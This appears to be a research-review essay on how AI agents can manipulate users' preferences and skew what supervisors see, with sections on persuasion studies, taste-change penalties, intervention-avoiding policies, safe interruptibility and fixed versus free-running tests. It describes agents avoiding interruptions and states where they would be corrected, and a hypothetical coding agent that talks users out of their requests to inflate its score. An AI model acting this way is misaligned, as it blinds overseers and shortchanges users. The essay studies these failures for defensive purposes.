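OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This could discourage flattery that people later regret. But if training rewards a model for how its users feel weeks later, it also creates an incentive to change what users want, which a myopic recommender lacks. People may be satisfied in the long run because a chatbot helped them, or because they have come to want what it provides.

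### The ability to persuade

An incentive to change people has little effect if a model can't change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of this ability, from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, an AI system or a human tried to convince each person of a position on a UK policy. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for hours, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

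In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points about ten months later. The earlier *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

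All these models had instructions to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without such instructions. Telling a model to argue for a side increased its influence by 3.5 percentage points in the pooled estimate, and the researchers found no effect without that instruction. In the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, a model that was not supposed to push people in any direction still moved their opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5. A model that argued for a side moved them by 0.96 points in the same direction. Models can therefore shift opinions when they are not meant to, and this could happen without any reward for it.

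A chatbot has fewer opportunities to persuade in everyday use than in a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued covertly against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

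The comparison suggests that getting someone to discuss a subject may be harder than persuading them once they do. The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only when the policy came up. A chatbot that also steered conversations toward the policy would have had more chances, though users might have noticed or lost interest. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world.

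Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues show a model changing users to increase its own reward. The researchers gave the models the goal of persuading people and did not train them on whether the changed opinions later led to better ratings. Contradicting people's political views might even lower a chatbot's ratings.

The methods may differ too. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny through deception. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI relied on large numbers of factual claims, not all of them accurate. Williams and colleagues' chatbots hid errors and left out risks. A model's skill in debate may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do to get a thumbs-up from a user.

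### Penalizing changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues' remedy is to make a recommender pay for changing people. They score every item a user chooses by the user's current tastes, and also by tastes that the recommender did not influence. The quantity to maximize at each step is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[u_t^{\top}x_t+\nu_1\,u_0^{\top}x_t+\nu_2\,(u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}})^{\top}x_t\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary engagement. The second scores the same item by u_0, the tastes the user started with. The third scores it by the tastes the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the second and third terms.

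Suppose an article scores 0.9 by a user's current tastes, 0.1 by their original tastes, and 0.2 by the tastes that random recommendations would have produced. With equal weights, its total is 1.2. An article that scores 0.6 on all three totals 1.8, so the recommender does better by showing the second article, although the user would find it less engaging now.

In the simulation, this greatly reduced the shift in tastes. The table gives total scores over a run:

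| Scored by | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic with penalty | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender was the most engaging, but its content had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company that sells advertising might not accept. The improvement in the lower two rows shows that training achieved the formula's objective, but it is not independent evidence that the users were better off.

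A real platform can't observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a network on records of what simulated users saw and chose, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. A penalized recommender trained with these predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users. The predictions overestimated the unpenalized long-term recommender's combined score (8.91, when the true figure was 6.33), but still ranked it below the penalized one. The method also assumes that designers know roughly how tastes lead to choices, and real people may change in ways the simulation leaves out.

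It is harder to decide which changes are legitimate. Using only people's original tastes as a baseline would penalize a recommender for introducing someone to jazz. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics on their own, and whose recommender then serves them poorly because it relies on their old interests. A baseline of random recommendations allows tastes to change, but it is a strange standard for natural development, because if most of a site's videos promote conspiracy theories, most of a random selection probably will too. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with versions of themselves who had access to all content and could take it all in, but nobody can collect data on such people.

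### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid ranking people's possible tastes. They call part of a situation, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. They aim to train an agent that has no incentive to influence the delicate part, for better or worse.

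Let U(a, Z) be the total reward when the agent takes action a and the delicate part of the situation develops as Z. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_a)\big]$$

where Z_a is how the delicate part develops after action a. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where ā is a default action. The agent still gets credit for what its action does to everything else. But the calculation treats the person's beliefs as if the agent had taken the default action, so it gains nothing by changing them.

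Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific calculation assumes that the person is still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it still responds to the change even though it has no incentive to cause it.

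MONA, a later method that rewards an agent only for immediate results and an overseer's approval, removes the incentive to control any future state. A path-specific objective can still reward long-term planning about everything outside the delicate part. For example, designers can let a news site earn readers' loyalty with good recommendations while removing its incentive to change their interests. But they have to decide in advance what counts as delicate.

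Designers also have to estimate Z_ā, which describes something that didn't happen. They can simulate how the person would have developed under a policy they trust, write a rule for how beliefs normally change, or freeze the beliefs at their current values. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally can't establish the required effects beyond a single step. Once a user has seen one set of articles, we can't also observe how that user would have developed after seeing another, so the calculation needs further assumptions or a simulator.

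As with context swapping, removing the incentive does not prevent accidental changes. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where context swapping had failed. Readers' interests drifted more slowly and accuracy barely fell, but their interests still drifted, as they do in that simulation even with random recommendations.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. They also note that this stability would fail if the articles that best match someone's present views also happened to radicalize them, because a recommender could then radicalize that person just by serving their current tastes well. A penalty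 on changes in taste could catch this, but only if its designers had already decided that the change was bad.

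## What can supervisors learn when the agent influences what they see?

An agent can affect a supervisor's judgment without changing the supervisor, because the supervisor sees only the situations that the agent enters. Suppose a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car less often than she did last year. The car may be driving better, or it may have started taking quieter streets, and her log of takeovers could look the same in both cases.

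The average number of corrections per step is

$$I(\pi)=\sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\phi(s,a)$$

where φ(s,a) is the probability that the supervisor steps in when the agent takes action a in state s. This has the same form as the earlier formula for average reward, so an agent can lower it by acting better in the states it visits or by visiting other states. The rate also depends on φ, which changes if the supervisor gets tired or begins to trust the agent.

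Suppose the driver corrects 2% of steps on quiet streets and 30% on difficult ones, and the car divides its time equally between them. The overall correction rate is 16%. If the car reduces its time on difficult streets to 20%, the rate falls to 7.6%. The rate would fall to the same level if the car kept its old routes but needed correction on only 13.2% of steps on difficult streets, or if the driver missed just over half of the mistakes she used to catch.

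### Correction rates in practice

For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report every time a car left autonomous mode. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the reports did not record the type of road, although driving mainly on highways probably leads to fewer takeovers than driving on crowded city streets. Some companies also left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that safety drivers' ability to supervise changes as the cars improve. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting takeover rate reflects both the system and the conditions in which the company tested it.

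The companies chose most of those conditions, so the reports are not evidence that the cars steered toward easy roads. But a car that chose its own routes would create the same problem. California has since dropped the reports. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says they did not provide "meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

A rising interruption rate can be just as hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on Claude Code, in which new users interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%. Yet experienced users also let the agent work without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. According to Anthropic, new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to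 interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Some robots decide when to ask for help, which gives them even more influence over what a supervisor sees. According to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), robots that ask when uncertain rarely ask in states they encounter often, even if a human would act differently there. Their supervisors therefore see few of their habitual mistakes.

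### Policies that avoid every stop

Pronovost and colleagues studied what an agent learns if its only goal is to avoid interventions. They look at the set of state-visitation distributions with the lowest possible correction rate:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\min}=\arg\min_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

Here d records how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two policies both avoid every stop, any policy whose visit frequencies are a blend of theirs does too, so the set usually contains many policies. Geometrically, the set is a flat side of the shape formed by all the distributions d that an agent could produce.

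The supervisor's behavior determines how useful this set is. If she stops every action except the best one, only the best policy remains. If she stops a single bad action in a single state, almost every policy remains, including ones that never attempt the task. Pronovost and colleagues measure the difference by the largest gap in true reward, r*, between any two members of the set:

$$\sup_{d,d'\in\mathcal{D}_{\min}}\langle d-d',\,r^{*}\rangle$$

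An agent that avoids all stops must also be doing the task well if this gap is small, but if the gap is large, supervisors can learn little about the agent's work from the absence of stops.

An agent that avoids stops also learns to avoid harmless-looking actions that make a later stop inevitable, as with the car and the icy bend. The same foresight lets the agent avoid a whole part of its task.

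The researchers prove that if the set contains at least two policies, no rule for picking one works for every task. Whichever policy the rule picks, another does better under some reward. Information about the task must therefore come from something other than the stops.

### The lunar lander

Pronovost and colleagues compared two ways of choosing. An existing method called RLIF gives the agent a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise, with a mild preference for varied actions. Nothing in this reward favors landing over any other way of avoiding stops. Their own method, RIFT, starts from a *prior policy* π₀, which already knows something about the task, and penalizes the agent for departing from it:

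$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

D_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and ω sets the size of the penalty. For the lander, ω was only 0.001, so avoiding stops mattered most, and the prior policy mainly helped choose among ways to avoid them.

When the supervisor stopped only fast descents near the ground, both methods learned to avoid stops. The RLIF lander did so by staying away from the ground, while the RIFT lander landed. The researchers then made the rule so strict that it also stopped some of the expert's own landings. RIFT learned to approach more slowly and sometimes circled back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done.

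Other tests used a broader supervisor, which could intervene in any state if the lander's action was much worse than the best one available. The researchers then made this supervision less reliable. These are the shares of successful landings, measured without the supervisor:

| Supervision during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on time | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
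| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of bad actions | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of bad actions | 20% | 95% |
| False alarms in about 95% of runs | 38% | 85% |
| False alarms in about 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, often with margins of error around 20 percentage points, so small differences within its column mean little. RIFT's advantage is clear in every row except the last. False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed mistakes do because each false alarm ends the run, which gives the lander less practice with later stages of the flight.

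RIFT's success depends on the knowledge already in the prior policy. In one test, a prior trained only to avoid stops landed in almost half of its runs, and RIFT barely improved it. So RIFT combines the stops with the agent's existing knowledge rather than extracting more information about the task from the stops themselves.

How the training program handles a stop also matters. When the program treated a stop as the end of the run, the lander could not collect any reward afterward, so it learned to avoid stops even though they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues avoided this by still counting the estimated value of the next state, as though the flight could have continued.

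All the supervisors were programs. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot in about 2,000 runs. Their replacement action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. This measures the quality of the replacements, not how often people stepped in unnecessarily. People's errors may also follow patterns, unlike the random errors in the lander tests. For example, if people watch less closely where the agent usually does well, the agent could develop bad habits there without anyone noticing.

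### A robot that stays indoors

An agent can learn to avoid interventions even if its designers never penalize them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Sorting earns 0.6 and carrying in a box earns 1, because the outdoor work is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If we count each trip as one task, trips earn 0.5 on average, so the robot earns more by staying indoors. A supervisor who counted shutdowns would then see none, but would not learn how well the robot carries boxes.

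A more precise example of the same point is an agent that can stay in one state or also use a second, where a supervisor sometimes interrupts it. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, using both states is worth 2, while staying in the first is worth 1.8. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time in the second state, using both is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account then never enters the second state, so the supervisor never gets to interrupt it.

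Such an agent also stops learning in the states it avoids. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models that had to decide whether to abandon a familiar action after it failed. Models that rarely switched before reinforcement learning did not learn the benefit of switching, and they switched even less after training.

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on the training method, for the same reason that SARSA and Q-learning produced different paths beside the cliff. When a shutdown replaces the robot's next action, SARSA lowers its estimate of the value of going outside, while Q-learning still estimates that value as though nobody would interrupt the trip.

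Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it eventually acts as well as an agent that expects no future ones. Such an agent doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and that SARSA has it after a small change.

One condition is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which it can't do if a supervisor always interrupts it in the same place. In their model, a request to interrupt therefore sometimes has no effect. One schedule they allow sets the chance that a request works to

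$$\theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of visits to that state and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, a request works 90% of the time on the 100th visit and 99% of the time on the 10,000th. This is a reasonable assumption in a simulation, but few people would accept an emergency stop that fails one time in ten. The proof also assumes a limited number of states that the agent can visit again and again, so it does not directly cover a coding agent whose every repository is different.

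### When the agent's action is not the one carried out

An interruption can make the action that takes place differ from the one an agent chose. So can a safety filter that blocks a robot's movement, or a worn motor that carries it out badly. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers all such cases by adding a rule P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π.

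They distinguish two ways in which an agent might respond. It might steer toward states where fewer changes occur, or it might alter its current action so that nothing changes it. Their analysis predicts different responses from different training methods:

| Training method | Learns to visit other states | Learns to alter its current action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no |
| SARSA, using the next action the agent intended | no | no |
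| SARSA, using the next action that took place | yes | no |
| Search for the policy with the highest total reward | yes | yes |

Experiments in small simulated environments matched these predictions. In one, the reward contained a flaw, and the agents that ignored supervision tried openly to exploit it. The supervisor kept stopping them, so they earned little reward. But Langlois and Everitt consider these agents arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see from their behavior that something is wrong with the reward.

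Ignoring changes to its actions can also harm an agent. In another environment, a robot can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Robots trained with methods that ignore interruptions drank the whisky, because those methods also ignored this loss of control. Robots trained with SARSA avoided it when SARSA learned from the actions actually taken. If designers record the move that the drunken robot intended and treat the random moves as part of how the environment responds, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky without learning to avoid its supervisor. Designers can't do this for some kinds of intervention, such as those that depend on how the agent would act in other states.

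Neither paper tests language models. Whole-task training scores runs as they happened, so if an interruption lowers the score, one would expect the model to learn from it, as the search for total reward does. A laboratory could reduce this effect by leaving interrupted runs out of training, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if it rains on half the robot's trips and the laboratory discards those runs, the robot never learns from what it did on the way out those times.

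### What to measure besides corrections

Task completion is the easiest measure to add. It would have exposed the hovering lander immediately. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, report both measures for a real robot arm that learned five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel:

| Training system | Tasks completed | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
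| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL needed about a quarter as much human intervention as HIL-SERL but completed fewer tasks, so ranking the two by intervention alone would favor the less successful one. A low rate of human intervention also doesn't mean that a robot learned alone, because the lower three systems in the table use automated helpers to correct the robot. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) nevertheless uses the share of steps with human intervention as its main measure in one comparison. Relying on this measure is less risky for a robot with a fixed task than for an agent that can choose its work.

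When an agent can choose its tasks, its completion rate should cover every task people assign it. If an agent receives 100 tasks, declines 30 and completes 65 of the rest, it succeeds at 93% of the tasks it attempts but only 65% of those it receives. The chatbot that talked users out of booking a trip would score even higher on the first measure, because users withdraw their requests and nobody counts those as failures.

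Supervisors need a record of what the agent declined, postponed or replaced. Some of this information already exists in the Claude Code data, which include the agent's reasons for stopping to ask a question. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%. Reviewers could check whether the approaches it offers usually include the one it handles best.

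For self-driving cars, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists new reporting requirements that include system failures, hard braking, miles traveled and immobilized vehicles. The count of immobilized vehicles would include a car that stopped whenever it was unsure, even if it caused few crashes, but would miss one that took a detour around every difficult junction. None of these studies or rules tests whether recording the situations an agent declines or redirects would reveal steering that a correction rate misses.

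Supervisors can also calculate the correction rate for a fixed mix of situations. In the opening example, the rate on an equal mix of quiet and difficult streets would stay at 16% if the car had only changed its routes, but fall to 7.6% if its driving had improved. The rate would also fall if the driver had become less attentive, so someone would still need to check her work. If the car had stopped using difficult streets altogether, supervisors would have no recent corrections on them to count.

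Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment, but to compare experts with novices. It matches about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by type of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's occupation. It also counts a success as verified only if firm evidence supports it, such as passing tests. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. If such sessions need more corrections than others, the overall correction rate would have fallen even if the agent had not improved.

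Matching can remove that effect, but not the effect of choices within a session. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, including which programming language to use. A supervisor can therefore see very different code in two sessions on the same task.

The most direct solution is for someone other than the agent to choose some of the situations. Lin, Deng and colleagues do part of this with scheduled probes, in which the robot's own policy runs without automated help for a set number of steps. The system checks whether the robot makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The probes get longer after the robot repeatedly passes this check, and shorter after it strays or causes a safety failure. Without these probes, the system might keep relying on automated help and never detect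 that the policy had improved.

These probes have run on real hardware, but the results above are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed. Each probe also begins wherever the robot is, which depends on its earlier actions. Starting the agent in a randomly chosen place, as Li and colleagues did in their mazes, removes that dependence. A supervisor could send the warehouse robot outside on randomly chosen mornings and count the boxes it brings in.

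## What do tests with fixed scenarios miss?

A supervisor who sends the warehouse robot outside on random mornings makes one of the robot's choices for it. In a *fixed-scenario test*, the evaluator makes all such choices, and every agent faces the same situations. Most tests of language models work this way. In a *free-running test*, the agent's actions determine which situations it faces later, as they do in ordinary use. The two kinds of test can rank the same agents differently.

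### The same success rates, averaged twice

Let g(s) be the share of attempts in which an agent succeeds from situation s. A fixed test averages these success rates over the evaluator's mix of situations, μ, and a free run averages them over the agent's own mix, d^π:

$$F=\sum_s \mu(s)\,g(s),\qquad R=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,g(s)$$

Suppose half of users' requests are familiar to two coding agents and half are unfamiliar. Agent A succeeds on 95% of familiar requests and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while agent B succeeds on 80% of both. When the agents run freely, B does each task as requested, but A turns 40 of every 50 unfamiliar requests into familiar ones, for example by persuading a user who wanted a Rust program to accept Python. As a result, 90% of A's work is familiar.

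| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, evenly split | 72.5% | 80% |
| Free run | 90.5% | 80% |
| Free run, counting only requests served as asked | 52.5% | 80% |

In the last row, A completes 47.5 of the 50 requests that were familiar from the start and 5 of the 10 unfamiliar ones it did not convert. It gets no credit for the 40 requests it converted.

The fixed test measures how well an agent handles work that someone else picked. The free run measures how often it succeeds at whatever it ends up doing. The last score matters most to a user who needed Rust, but it underrates A if most users only wanted a working program.

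A free run can also lower an agent's score. If A's mistakes led it into unfamiliar states so often that it spent 80% of its time there, it would score 59%.

### Driving on recorded data

Developers of self-driving systems use both kinds of test. In an *open-loop* test, the system looks at a recorded drive and plans a path, and the evaluator usually measures how close that path is to the human driver's. The recording then continues unchanged, whatever the system planned. In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives a simulated car and has to deal with the results. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes open-loop tests as scoring a system in the states the expert driver visited, and closed-loop tests as scoring it in the states it reaches itself.

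Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two tests could reverse a ranking. They used nuPlan, a simulator that builds 15-second scenes from real driving data. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (simple rules for following a lane and keeping a distance) | 38 | 77 |
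| PDM-Open (a small trained network) | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, with a simulated trial of 15 possible paths) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with a trained correction) | 84 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human's drive | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of the four planners, although it receives no information about other vehicles. In one scene it picked the same lane as the human, but its small errors added up until it left the road. IDM picked a different lane, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. The human's drive scores only 80 in the closed-loop test, because the simulated traffic no longer moves as it did in the recording.

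PDM-Hybrid's correction changes only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the correction didn't affect how the car drove, even though it doubled the open-loop score.

These results don't isolate the effect of who chooses the situations, because the two tests also reward different things, one resemblance to a human and the other safety, progress and comfort. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test that helps separate the two effects. It keeps recorded scenes and traffic that doesn't react, but simulates the planned path for four seconds and scores it for collisions, staying on the road and progress.

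*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from both kinds of test. Distance from the human's path did not reliably predict closed-loop scores across seven systems (a rank correlation of −0.36, which could easily be chance). The NAVSIM score predicted them well across eight systems (a correlation of 0.90). Much of the earlier disagreement therefore probably came from what the older tests measured. But eight systems is a small sample, the systems differ in their sensors and training, and a single system's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

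Some differences in rank remained. A system called SafeDrive came third on recorded scenes but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the scoring rules they used for this comparison report slow driving separately. They also suggest a more general cause they call the snowball effect. Driving slightly too slowly has little effect over four seconds, but over a whole route it can make the car miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time.

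### Conversations spread over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison for language models, tested 15 models on the same tasks presented in two ways. In the first, a single message contained everything the model needed. For a task about a boy making snowballs, it gave the number he makes per hour, how many melt and how many he wants. In the second, a simulated user first asked only how long the boy would need, then supplied one detail at a time.

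Average performance was 39% lower when the details came gradually. Rewording explains little of this, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received the same fragments together in one message. Over ten repeats of each conversation, a model's good runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on that answer.

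Newer models still have this weakness, but not in every task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, whose average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% over several turns. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | Code | Math | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% → 93% | 95% → 77% | 94% → 43% | 87% → 41% |
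| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% → 88% | 95% → 65% | 94% → 42% | 95% → 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 95% | 98% → 56% | 93% → 36% | 94% → 38% |

When the user also proposed a change and then rejected it, the average across the eight models fell further, to 47.4%, although the task had not changed. Many of the new wrong answers contained the rejected detail.

The database results should be read with caution. Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks over several turns, although they come from different developers. Such close agreement suggests that something in the test limits all of them, perhaps how the simulated user words the details.

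*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used scripted users who revealed details, revised them and switched tasks. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on repairs to real software. The second drop amounts to three of the 50 repair tasks and could be chance. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, though this may be because later questions are harder.

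Training can reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), five small open models closed much of the gap by learning from their own answers to the same tasks stated in full in a single message.

### How much damage a model's own replies do

A model's earlier replies are part of its current state, so a model that guesses wrongly at the start has put itself in a worse position. But spreading a task over several turns also makes it harder in other ways. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations to separate these effects. They kept the user messages, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

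Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with one word raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading the task over turns had lowered scores by 0.186 on average across the five models, so removing the replies recovered only about 15% of the loss. Scores rose by 0.223 for tool calls but fell by 0.133 for code, probably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. In a smaller sample, neutral filler of the same length as each reply helped as much as one word did, so the improvement did not come from having less text to read.

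Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Chance could account for much of this, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. If each rerun had a 15% chance of improving the result by luck, at least one of six would do so in about 62% of conversations. Tests of this kind therefore need to include reruns with no reply replaced, for comparison.

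All these conversation tests fall between fixed and free-running ones. The model writes part of its own context, but it can't change what the user wants. Laban and colleagues' simulated user reveals one task in pieces until none are left, and Tack and colleagues' user follows a script that always ends with the original task. These tests can detect an agent that makes its own situation worse, but not one like A that raises its score by replacing the request.

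### Why old data can't replace a free run

If evaluators already know how an agent divides its time, they may not need a free run. For agent A, weighting the fixed-test results of 95% and 50% by 90% and 10% gives the correct free-running score of 90.5%.

Reweighting the test results works only if the fixed test covers every kind of state the agent reaches. Suppose A spends 70% of its time on familiar work, 10% on unfamiliar work and 20% on something the test left out, such as repairing a half-converted project. The first two contribute 71.5 points. The third could contribute anything from 0 to 20, and reweighting can't narrow that range.

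Logs from an earlier agent have the same limitation. The standard method, *importance sampling*, gives each logged run of H steps a weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_1\mid s_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{\pi(a_H\mid s_H)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_H\mid s_H)}$$

Here π is the new agent's policy and π_old is the policy that produced the log. A run that the new agent would produce twice as often as the old one counts double. Jiang and Xie explain that the weighted average is correct in expectation only if the old agent had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old agent never offered Python to a user who asked for Rust, the log contains no conversations that followed such an offer.

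Even when the log covers every action, long tasks can make the estimate useless. Suppose the old agent chose randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new agent always picks the first. Only about one logged run in a million matches the new agent's behavior, and the rest get a weight of zero. Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon".

Methods that estimate the value of each state can avoid this problem, because different runs may pass through the same states. They still need data from the states the new agent visits. Two conversations are rarely identical, so evaluators would have to treat similar ones as the same state, and the estimate would depend on whether that assumption is true.

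### What fixed tests do better

A fixed test gives every agent the same cases, so evaluators can compare agents case by case. It also takes much less time to run. Wang and colleagues report that a closed-loop driving test can take hours per system, while an open-loop test is far faster and gives almost the same result every time.

Fixed tests can also reach rare situations. If a dangerous state occurs in one run in 10,000, a test with 1,000 free runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. An evaluator who knows of the danger can set up 200 such cases in an afternoon.

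Fixed scenarios are most useful when an agent would otherwise avoid the situation being tested. A free run of the simulated lander that learned to stay in the air would not show how it lands, and its supervisor could not learn this from its low correction rate either. If a gust of wind later pushed it toward the ground, nobody would know what it would do. A test that starts it just above the ground would show this immediately.

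A fixed test covers only situations that someone thought to include, and it doesn't show how often an agent would get into them. An agent that fails in half of its emergencies may be safer overall than one that fails in a tenth of them, if the first agent causes far fewer emergencies.

### The simulated user is part of the result

To test an agent in an unscripted conversation, researchers need someone for it to talk to. Real people are expensive and don't behave consistently, so researchers usually have another language model play the user. That model shifts the conversation toward its own habits, just as two models in a debate influence each other.

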